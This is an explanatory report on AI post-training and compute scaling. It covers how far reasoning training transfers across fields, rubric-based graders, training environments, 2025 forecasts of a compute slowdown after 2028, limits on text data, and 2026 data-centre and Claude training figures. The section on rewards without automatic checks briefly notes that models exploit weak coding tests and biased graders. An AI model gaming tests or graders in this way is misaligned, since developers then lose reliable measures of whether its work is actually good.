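The disagreement arises partly because the replies to the Tsinghua paper each changed a different condition, such as the length of training, the source of the solutions or the measure of success, as *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) points out. Elicitation is the better description under the original conditions. Elicitation can still improve a model a great deal, because an ability that appears once in 256 attempts is useful only if someone can pick out the correct answer. A test suite can do that for code, but nobody has such a checker for a business plan or a legal opinion, so making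 the first attempt reliable is worth far more than pass@256 implies.

### Transfer to other fields

The clearest evidence that mathematical training helps on other tasks comes from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same mathematics problems. One version had reasoning training with GRPO, and the other had supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. All scores are percentages.

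| Test | Base model | Reasoning training | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
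| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Hallucination (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reasoning training on mathematics alone improved all the other scores, while imitation training lowered most of them. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between the two methods among more than 20 published models.

The size of the transfer is less clear. The average score across science, coding, planning and medicine rose from 30.2 to 51.0 (the paper prints 60.0, apparently by mistake). Two thirds of that gain comes from planning, where even the model trained by imitation improved sixfold. The base model scored only 10.7 on planning, so it probably had trouble giving answers in the expected form, which almost any training can fix. Without planning, the average gain is 9.5 points, compared with 26 in mathematics.

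The same problem distorts the study's Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain in other fields by the relative gain in mathematics, so the individual scores are a better guide. A second imitating model got worse at coding and medicine but still scored 741.5 on the index, against 79.6 for the model with reasoning training. It scored so high because its planning score had risen from a very low base and it had gained little in mathematics.

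A larger experiment found almost no transfer. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), Tan, Geng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters the same reasoning training on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The models improved on other mathematics tests, but their coding and science scores barely changed. Some larger models, particularly those with 14 billion parameters, got worse at logic puzzles.

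The two studies differ in several ways that could matter. Tan and colleagues used an older generation of models and limited solutions to 4,096 tokens. Their science and logic tests had only 200 questions each, too few to detect a gain of two or three points. But they should have detected a gain of 15 points, like the one Huan and colleagues found in science. Transfer seems to depend heavily on the model and the training setup.

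Newer experiments also give mixed results. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports reasoning training of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one field at a time: mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training in other fields interfered more with mathematics and science than with logic and puzzles, so training in one field may help in another without the reverse being true.

*ROSS* (2026) reports further training of a stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on a selection of its own attempts. Training on mathematics improved all its coding and instruction-following scores. Training on code left mathematics about the same, with one AIME year down 1.8 points, another up 1.6 and a third competition up 2.7. This was supervised training, which did so much damage in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Training on all of the model's own correct mathematics solutions, without further selection, improved coding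 and instruction following even more. The earlier damage may therefore have come from copying another model's style rather than from supervised training itself.

Training on mathematics can help in nearby fields, and reasoning training usually does little harm elsewhere. The gains outside mathematics are smaller and much less consistent. None of these studies tests months of professional work in a field like law or management.

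### What a larger base model adds

Tan and colleagues' experiment is also the best available test of how model size affects reasoning training, since the models differed in size but had the same architecture and the same practice problems. They found that the share of problems a model fails falls as a power of the compute spent on reasoning training:

failure rate ∝ compute^(−k), where k = Kmax / (1 + N0 / N)

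Here N is the number of parameters, and k is a measure of learning speed, unrelated to the k in pass@k. One fit for the base models gives Kmax = 0.152 and N0 = 17.4 billion. With these values, ten times more reasoning training cuts the failure rate by 10% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 20% for one with 32 billion and 25% for one with 72 billion. The cut can't exceed 30%, however large the model is. Tan and colleagues estimated these values from models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the formula predicted the learning speed of the 72-billion-parameter model well. Meta's Llama 3 models followed the same pattern.

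So larger models learn more from reasoning training, as they did in the chess experiments in the previous section, but with diminishing returns. In this study, the benefit of size was limited to mathematics, and the larger models showed no more transfer to coding or science than the smaller ones.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good later training of any kind. They collected results for about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and tested more than 2,000 others. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute. Using a high percentile instead of the maximum keeps a few odd results from setting the limit.

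At 1e24 FLOP, the attainable score was 83% for following instructions, 54% for hard mathematics, 56% for MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge in many subjects) and 42% for GPQA. Later training raised scores a lot in mathematics and instruction following, where base models scored far below the attainable level. On MMLU-Pro, base models were already close to that level.

Progress over time was just as uneven across tests. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best scores among models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics over the period they studied, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Curves fitted to older models still described newer ones well on four of the six tests, with mathematics the main exception. This suggests that training after pretraining can make a small model excellent at mathematics, but that broad knowledge still requires more pretraining.

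However, the test format may exaggerate the contrast. For the four stable tests, which include MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the leaderboard's standard setup compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. The model doesn't write out any reasoning first, so most of what it learned in reasoning training can't help. The mathematics test lets it write out a solution. The data also come from many developers with different methods, so we can't separate the effect of reasoning training from that of fine-tuning, distillation or practice on similar questions. The finding about knowledge is still plausible, because a model can't work out most facts by thinking longer, but the stable GPQA curve is much weaker evidence against transfer.

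### Rewards without an automatic check

If practice on mathematics and code transfers only partly, developers can train on other work directly. For most work, no program can check whether the result is good. One solution is to have another model grade it. The grader may compare two answers, or it may use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for a medical answer might give three points for naming the likely diagnosis, two for recommending the right test and minus four for suggesting a dangerous drug. The total replaces the reward of 1 or 0 in ordinary reasoning training, and the rest of the method can stay the same.

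Almost any request can serve as a task, although experts may have to write or check the rubrics. The main additional requirement is compute. Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token report, and a grader of the same size reads it and writes a 1,000-token judgement. Generating the report and training on it takes 80,000 FLOP per parameter, and the grader adds 22,000, or about 28%. Using a larger grader or several judgements per report could easily make grading the largest use of compute.

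The quality of the grades is a harder problem. GRPO compares solutions to the same task, so adding a point to every solution's grade does no harm, but a grader that prefers long or confident answers is a serious problem because training will reinforce those features. Models already exploit weak tests in coding, and a grader's judgement is usually easier to exploit than a test suite. More compute can produce more judgements, but it can't correct an error they all share.

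### More varied training environments

The other proposal is to keep automatic checks but build far more kinds of practice tasks, which developers call environments. One might be a copy of an online shop where the model has to process a refund and a program checks whether it went through.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the most ambitious case for this approach in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. Before GPT-3, developers trained a language model on general text and then fine-tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 was trained on so much varied text that it could handle many new tasks from a few examples. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage, where models practice on a narrow range of tasks and their skills transfer poorly to others. They think training on thousands of varied environments would bring a similar change.

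They also estimate how much practice material this would take. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years without a break at five minutes each. They put R1's reasoning training at 6e23 FLOP. A thousandfold increase, to 6e26 FLOP, would bring it to the scale of a large pretraining run. If compute per task-hour stayed the same, that would require tasks that would take a person 6,000 years, which they round to 10,000. Large software projects such as the game GTA V took a similar amount of human work.

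Writing that many tasks by hand would be slow and expensive. If each hour of task time took one hour of paid work at $100, 10,000 years of tasks would cost almost $9 billion. Barnett and colleagues therefore propose "replication training", in which a model gets a detailed description of an existing program and has to build a copy that behaves identically. The internet has plenty of software to copy, and each copy can be checked against the original. They admit that good tests would still take a lot of engineering, and they doubt that models trained this way would become competent managers.

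The estimate of 10,000 years is sensitive to its assumptions, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. If R1's reasoning training took only 1.4e23 FLOP, the lower figure from the previous section, the same calculation gives about 26,000 years. But developers can also use each task more heavily. Making 32 times as many attempts per problem, as in *BroRL*, would cut 6,000 years to fewer than 200. Tan and colleagues also found that a model could practise on the same problems up to 25 times without a noticeable loss in performance, though 100 repetitions led to overfitting. However, repeating tasks reduces only the number a developer needs, and the argument depends on their variety.

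Mechanize, the authors' company, builds such environments, so it benefits if developers accept the argument. Other evidence gives the argument some support. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one group of visual tasks at a time and tested them on the others. Among tasks that take a single answer, training on a broad group transferred well, but narrow training could teach a habit that was wrong for other tasks. In games that take many moves, transfer was much weaker and sometimes negative. This weakens the GPT-3 comparison, because real jobs are more like the games.

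What each environment contains may also matter more than how many there are. A thousand shallow copies of an online shop, for example, would add little. Developers can now generate environments in bulk, and Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) say in *Echoverse* that this has moved the bottleneck to what each one contains. For training models to use computer programs, they emphasise how much realistic behaviour an environment has and whether it targets interactions where the model fails.

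AI companies take this approach seriously. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. Spending that much would make little sense if training on a few kinds of mathematics and coding problems were enough to improve models at other tasks, though some of the money may have been for harder coding tasks.

Model graders need extra compute and judgement that is hard to exploit during training, while environments need tasks built by people or other models. A developer with ten times more chips can run more attempts in its existing environments, but the chips alone don't provide new kinds of tasks. This affects when broader gains could arrive, which a later section discusses.

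### Why frontier models don't settle the question

The strongest models should be the best test of whether reasoning training carries over to other tasks. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared, which is encouraging, but the index is a combined score, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from fields outside mathematics and code.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, write that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o in writing, medicine and office work came from later training and longer reasoning rather than a larger base model. That would be good evidence that later training can produce broad gains. However, this is a claim by outside analysts, and Epoch AI thought o3 might have been based on GPT-4.1 instead.

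Even if the base model were confirmed, the cause of those gains would be unclear. If a 2026 model writes better contracts than its predecessor, the improvement may come from training on mathematics, training on contracts with lawyers' rubrics, better pretraining data, more inference compute, or some combination of these. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the mixture of tasks in their training, so outsiders can't tell which tests cover fields the model wasn't trained on. The experiments that control the mixture used models with at most 72 billion parameters and far less reasoning training. To measure transfer at the frontier, a company would have to train one version of a model only on mathematics and code, train another on everything, and publish both sets of results.

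## The 2025 forecasts of a slowdown after about 2028

If broader abilities need larger base models or more reasoning training, when they arrive depends on how long compute keeps growing. Epoch AI's 2024 study of physical limits concluded that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. In 2025, several forecasters argued that growth would slow around 2028 anyway, because investors would stop raising budgets, larger projects would take longer to build, runs could not usefully get much longer, and developers would run short of text.

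### When budgets stop growing

Vladimir Nesov made the financial argument for a slowdown in *Slowdown After 2028*, published in spring 2025. He compared the largest training systems at two-year intervals, assuming 3.5-month runs at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The last two rows were projections.

| Year | Training system | Peak speed | Cost | Feasible run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2e18 FLOP/s | | 2e25 FLOP |
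| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1e20 FLOP/s | $4–5 billion | 3e26 FLOP |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's Abilene site | 1.1e21 FLOP/s | $22–28 billion | 4e27 FLOP |
| 2028 | Not specified | 1.5e22 FLOP/s | $140 billion | 5e28 FLOP |

Speed rises about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55x a year. Part of the increase comes from cheaper computing. An H100 system cost about $45,000 per 1e15 FLOP/s, with everything included, and a Blackwell system about $22,000, so a dollar buys roughly 1.4 times as much each year. The rest comes from larger budgets, which Nesov estimated were growing 2.35x a year. At that pace a 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which he called "borderline plausible", and a 2030 system $770 billion. He thought nobody would pay that unless AI had already become a transformative commercial success.

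Once budgets stop rising, training compute grows only 1.4x a year, as computing gets cheaper. Compute for the systems in the table grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase at 1.4x a year would take ln(2000) / ln(1.4) = 22.6 years, until about 2050.

One of several objections from readers of the essay was that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink, making training systems cheaper. Nesov replied that removing every avoidable margin would cut the cost of a system by about 60% at most, which would save 2.8 years out of 22.5. If prices fell before 2029, training compute would also grow faster before the slowdown, making the slowdown sharper by comparison.

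Another reader started from the supply of silicon wafers. AI chips took up only 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced production, so their output could grow quickly for a while by using spare capacity. For the next three years, he estimated that computing power per area of silicon would grow 1.35x a year, production of AI chips 1.65x, and the largest run's share of those chips 1.5x. Together these give 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's figure. After that, the largest run's share can't keep rising, and production can grow only as fast as companies build new factories. He guessed that production would then grow 1.3x a year and computing power per area 1.2x, or 1.56x in total.

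Nesov arrived at almost the same rate by looking at spending. The largest projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year. If AI budgets grow at a similarly modest pace, about 1.1x a year, compute grows 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54x a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase moves from 2050 to about 2045. This is more believable than flat budgets, which would be strange for two decades in an industry with growing sales. However, Nesov expected growth to be uneven, with a crash in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower level.

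Growth may also be slower than this because chip companies pay for research out of sales. If spending on chips levels off, chips may stop improving at the usual rate. Nesov accepted that this would slow growth further, though he noted that price-performance had kept improving for decades through changes that were hard to predict.

Nesov's later figures imply a less abrupt slowdown. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of short posts, he estimated that buildings and power bring the cost of Abilene to $40–45 billion, so budgets would reach any given ceiling sooner. He has since put the best models of 2026 at about 1e27 FLOP, a quarter of what he had thought feasible, and those of 2031 at perhaps 2e29. At that growth rate of 2.9x a year, models would reach 5e28 FLOP in late 2029. He also expects each tenfold increase in total parameters to take longer than the last: one year for the increase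 ending in 2026, two years for the one ending in 2028 and four years for the one ending in 2032.

OpenAI's reported spending projections up to 2030 also implied a slowdown, with its compute growing at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used these projections to estimate how the slowdown would affect time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI agent completes with a given probability.

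Their model assumes that finding better methods takes experiments, which need compute. Slower compute growth therefore holds back both training runs and methods, and in the model the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. With the slowdown, an agent that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

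The size of the delay is more useful than the dates, which assume that horizons would otherwise keep doubling every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025. The model also does not account for AI systems improving methods without more compute. The evidence comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which horizons rise roughly as a power of compute but level off slightly at the highest levels of compute. A reader of Nesov's essay also expected a lag, with progress becoming obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032 if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029.

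### Larger projects take longer

Even with willing investors, a thousandfold increase can't happen all at once. In September 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued that investors would pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how much the resulting products earned, and then decide whether to fund the next one. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

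Each of these steps also takes longer than the one before. Edelman and Ho define lead time as the period between planning a project to build a new model and deploying that model. They estimated it for different levels of investment:

| Main constraint | A developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
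| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, investment rises about 10,000-fold and lead time rises by 4.5 years, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase in investment. The article is not quite consistent, since it later gives eight months per tenfold increase and adds that the true figure might be four months.

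OpenAI probably owned or rented compute worth more than $15 billion at the time, and the amount was growing 2.2x a year. On that trend, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

The five-year delay depends heavily on the assumption that investors wait for results. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion, a 67-fold increase, adds only 1.8 years to the lead time, so if companies started every project on the old schedule, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive less than two years late. The delay reaches five years only if investors hold back each investment until the previous one has shown results, so that the delays accumulate. Edelman and Ho acknowledge that better forecasts of economic returns could shorten this wait, and that companies can apply for permits before they have funding.

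Construction has also been faster than the table suggests. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Epoch AI (2025) found that building a gigawatt site can take two years or less. For the large sites that Epoch AI tracks, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years.

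However, these figures don't include the whole lead time. Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show that construction has begun, and stops when the site reaches a gigawatt. Planning, finding a site and arranging finance come before that period, and training comes after it.

Chip factories are the stronger part of the argument. TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, and an investment of $300 billion might require tens or hundreds of millions of chips. A developer can't shorten the wait for more chips by building data centres faster. New production equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and TSMC's factory in Arizona was expected to take about three years to build, not counting permits.

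Edelman and Ho apply their argument to a developer's total compute, and they note that the largest training runs could keep growing 5x a year for one or two more years by taking a bigger share of that total. If the dollar value of a developer's compute grows 2.2x a year and each dollar buys 1.4x as much computing power each year, total computing power grows about 3.1x a year. A run that grows 5x a year must then increase its share about 1.6x a year. A developer that began with a quarter of its compute in the largest run would have about two thirds there after two years, leaving only a third for experiments and users.

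### Runs can't get much longer

Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI found that training time for the five largest language models at any given time has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x.

Longer runs become less worthwhile because of what a developer misses by starting early. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An earlier start gives it more training time but commits it to older chips and older methods. If methods improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, the medians Epoch AI used, effective compute at the deadline is proportional to

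L × (3 × 1.35)^(−L)

where L is the length of the run in years. This is largest when L = 1 / ln(4.05) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. Its 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If methods improve only 2x a year, the best length is about 12 months.

The curve of effective compute against run length is quite flat near its maximum. A six-month run achieves 94% of the best possible effective compute, and lengthening a run from 3.5 months to 8.6 adds only 36%, although it uses the chips for almost two and a half times as long. Developers therefore have little reason to extend runs to the limit.

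If training runs keep getting longer at the past rate, they would reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in raw compute would then slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x. The lengthening of runs also explains most of the difference between Epoch AI's growth rate and Nesov's. Nesov's 3.55x covers only the speed of training systems, and multiplying it by 1.4 for longer runs gives about 5x.

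Developers can make up for the lost growth by using more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters. Epoch AI also thinks that, with some engineering work, they can add chips during a run instead of waiting for every chip to arrive before starting. But keeping up 5x growth without longer runs would require budgets to rise about 1.4 times faster each year than they otherwise would.

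The limit on run length would rise if progress slowed. If methods improved only 1.5x a year and hardware still improved 1.35x, the best length would be 17 months. A slowdown in spending could therefore bring a one-time increase in training compute as developers lengthen their runs, which Nesov also expected. Going from 3.5 months to 8.6 would increase compute by less than three years of growth at 1.4x a year.

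### Why mixture-of-experts models need more text

Nesov's other main argument was that pretraining would run out of natural text at about the same time as budgets stopped growing. He based it on experiments by Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) in *Parameters vs FLOPs*. They used compute budgets of 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP to train mixture-of-experts models in which up to 98% of the experts (separate blocks of parameters) were inactive for any given token.

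Inactive experts give a model more capacity without adding computation per token. At a fixed compute budget, the best model with inactive experts therefore has fewer active parameters than the best dense model. Since compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens, it can be trained on more tokens.

Nesov read the model sizes off one of their charts. At 1e21 FLOP, the best dense model has 2.9 billion parameters, while the best model with 95% of its experts inactive has 1.3 billion active parameters. By the formula, the dense model trains on 57 billion tokens and the sparse one on 128 billion, so tokens per active parameter rise about fivefold, from 20 to 99.

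In *Slowdown After 2028* he estimated that this ratio is three times the dense value when one expert in eight is active, and six times when one in 32 is. He started from the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta had found best for Llama 3 405B, which gives 120 and 240. The number of tokens for a given budget is then

tokens = √(tokens per active parameter × compute / 6)

For his 2026 run, the formula gives √(240 × 4e27 / 6) = 4e14, or 400 trillion tokens. The table applies it to both of his later runs.

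| Run | Dense model | One expert in 8 active | One expert in 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, 4e27 FLOP | 160 trillion | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 2028, 5e28 FLOP | 580 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

The pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected before 2023 held about 240 trillion tokens before filtering. Qwen 3 trained on 36 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Nesov calculated that 40 trillion tokens repeated five times would supply half of what the sparsest 2026 model needs. For 2028, a developer would have to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times.

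The multipliers come from runs at least four million times smaller than 4e27 FLOP, so they could be far off at that scale. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found in separate experiments that sparser models have fewer active parameters at the optimum and reach a lower loss at every budget. Abnar and colleagues also found that the optimal number of active parameters falls faster with sparsity at larger budgets, which could make the shortage worse than Nesov estimated.

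But according to Nesov, mixture-of-experts models reach the same loss as dense models with three to six times less compute and the same amount of text, so they don't waste data. By his figures, if the 2026 model saves a factor of six, the equivalent dense model would take 2.4e28 FLOP and, at 40 tokens per parameter, would also train on 400 trillion tokens. The text runs out at a lower level of compute because the mixture-of-experts model needs less compute to reach the same loss. Switching back to dense models would use more compute without improving the result.

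Developers can also depart from the optimal ratio by training a larger model on less text, at some cost in loss.

### What repeated and synthetic text can recover

Optimal compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so repeating the data a few times can support a much larger training run. At 240 tokens per active parameter, one pass over 40 trillion tokens supports a run of 4e25 FLOP, and five passes support 1e27 FLOP if repeated tokens are as good as new ones.

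How good they are depends on the number of passes. Research from 2023, summarised in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), found that up to four passes cost almost nothing and that the benefit then falls quickly. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the decline in more detail. They trained models on repeated text and compared each with a model of the same size trained once on new text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half at a number of passes given by

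passes ≈ 2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

With 240 tokens per parameter, this comes to about 10 passes. Training on 40 trillion tokens 10 times would be worth about as much as training on 220 trillion new tokens, a little over half of what Nesov's 2026 model needs. The 14 passes he forecasts for 2028 would be past the halfway point.

The formula may set the limit on passes too high here. Chai and Xiong fitted it to models with 23 to 361 million parameters, and their results don't show whether to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model or only the active ones. If total parameters are about 32 times the active ones, 240 tokens per active parameter is only 7.5 per total parameter, and the limit falls to between four and five passes. They also found that, for the same amount of text, the best number of passes falls as models get larger. In one set of experiments, it dropped from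 about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Past a certain point, more compute raised the predicted loss however they divided it between model size and repetition.

Different training methods can push that point back. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited themselves to 200 million tokens and allowed unlimited compute. With ordinary training, the models eventually fitted their training text too closely and got worse on new text, which is called overfitting. The researchers prevented this by using up to 30 times the usual strength of weight decay, which keeps parameters small. They also trained several models separately and combined their predictions. They estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best result.

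That figure is a projection for infinitely many, infinitely large models, and the experiment used 200,000 times less text than a 40-trillion-token dataset. Some of the benefit is achievable in practice, though. Kim and colleagues trained one model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the gain from combining them.

Heavy repetition can also conflict with the limit on run length. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best result with unlimited compute can require too many successive updates to finish by a realistic deadline. More chips don't fully solve this, for the same reason that latency limited the runs in Epoch AI's 2024 study. The 2026 paper covers dense models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and warns that its conclusions are especially likely to change for mixture-of-experts models.

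Developers can instead generate text with a model. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes using a small model to rewrite web pages as questions and answers or as teaching material. This costs less and covers a wider range of subjects than having a large model write everything from scratch. *RePro* (2025) uses rewriting to recover pages that developers would normally throw away. But it also warns that indiscriminate use of synthetic text can cause model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output produce less varied text and generalise less well. A rewritten page also contains few facts that weren't in the original, so rewriting can't fully replace new text.

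A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* suggested a more ambitious approach for mathematics and code. A model with reasoning training could write solutions, a checker could keep the correct ones, and the next base model could train on them. If that model solved on the first attempt problems that its predecessor had solved only occasionally, further reasoning training might extend its abilities again. The reader was unsure whether the cycle would continue or level off.

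Nesov expected that developers who ran short of text would use their compute for video or for reasoning training, which needs suitable problems rather than more web pages.

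## What was built and trained in 2026

Companies installed about as much computing capacity in 2026 as the forecasts had assumed, but some of the best models were trained with far less compute than the largest system could provide. Nesov had calculated that this system could complete a training run of 4e27 FLOP. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, which is less than a fortieth of that.

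### New data centres and spending

The largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Its 1.5 million H100-equivalents have a peak speed of about 1.5e21 FLOP/s, somewhat more than the 1.1e21 that Nesov had projected for OpenAI's Abilene site. The largest systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s, so the largest system has grown 15-fold in a little over two years, doubling every six or seven months.

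That pace may not last. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no other site overtakes it, the computing power of the largest site will grow only about 2.2x a year until then. Industry-wide growth has already slowed. The computing power of newly sold chips grew roughly 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

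The leading AI companies have expanded faster than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing capacity in H100 equivalents from the data centre power capacity that OpenAI has published.

| End of year | OpenAI's data centre power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | about 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | about 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | about 1.7 million |

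This is 17-fold growth in two years, or about 4x a year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company's compute budget for 2026 was $50 billion, about three times what it spent the year before. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. With more efficient chips, that would mean roughly another fourfold increase in computing power.

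Anthropic is smaller but growing quickly. It spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to a Reuters report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Leaked*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that it spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. It also rents xAI's older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2, the largest data centre, for up to $15 billion a year, so xAI can't use all of Colossus 2 for its own models.

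Anthropic has also signed contracts for much more capacity. Reuters put its commitments at $518 billion, and Tom's Hardware calculated about $800 billion. The five largest deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, while Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. The contracts are good evidence of the company's plans, but it can pay for them only if revenue keeps growing very fast or investors cover the difference.

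### The leading companies' share of AI compute

OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the industry because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are rougher than its usual data, particularly for Google and Meta, which also use their chips to serve cloud customers and to recommend posts and advertisements.

| Developer | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
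|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | probably under half of Google's 4 million |
| Meta's AI lab | a fraction of Meta's 2.3 million |
| All AI chips in operation worldwide | 12 to 16 million |

Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but data centres take time to install them. About 16 million were running if chips enter use three months after sale, or about 12 million if they take six months. The 3.4 million at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were therefore 21–28% of those running, which Epoch AI gives as 20–30%. The labs at Google and Meta had perhaps another 15%. Smaller developers, users of freely available models, and AI for images, biology and robotics probably account for much of the rest.

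A company's compute can grow faster than the world's total only while its share rises. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40% after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the total. If all five companies start with a combined 40% and grow at the same rate, they reach 80% in 2.4 years.

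Growth in total computing power is likely to slow too. The total tripled in 2025, but if sales of new computing power continue to grow only 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at about that rate.

Spending more could in principle solve this, but total spending on AI chips and data centres will already approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If a dollar buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing power each year, spending must roughly triple each year for computing power to grow fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

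A company can still scale up a single training run faster than its total compute by giving that run a larger share of the total. At Anthropic, the share used by a single run appears to have been very small.

### How much compute the Claude models took

The new figures come from Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, two Anthropic founders who worked on the 2020 scaling laws. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. McCandlish added on X that people often overestimate the compute used to train them. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP, and many took much less, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Based on McCandlish's posts, the forum user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*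 that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

In a reply to backslashN, Nesov argued that "most" leaves room for important exceptions. Older Opus models and the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models could make up a majority of Anthropic's releases, while the most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 1e26 FLOP. He suspected that Opus 5.5 did too, and thinks the models below that limit probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. This reading is possible because Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's best model before Mythos, so it also pushed the frontier when it came out.

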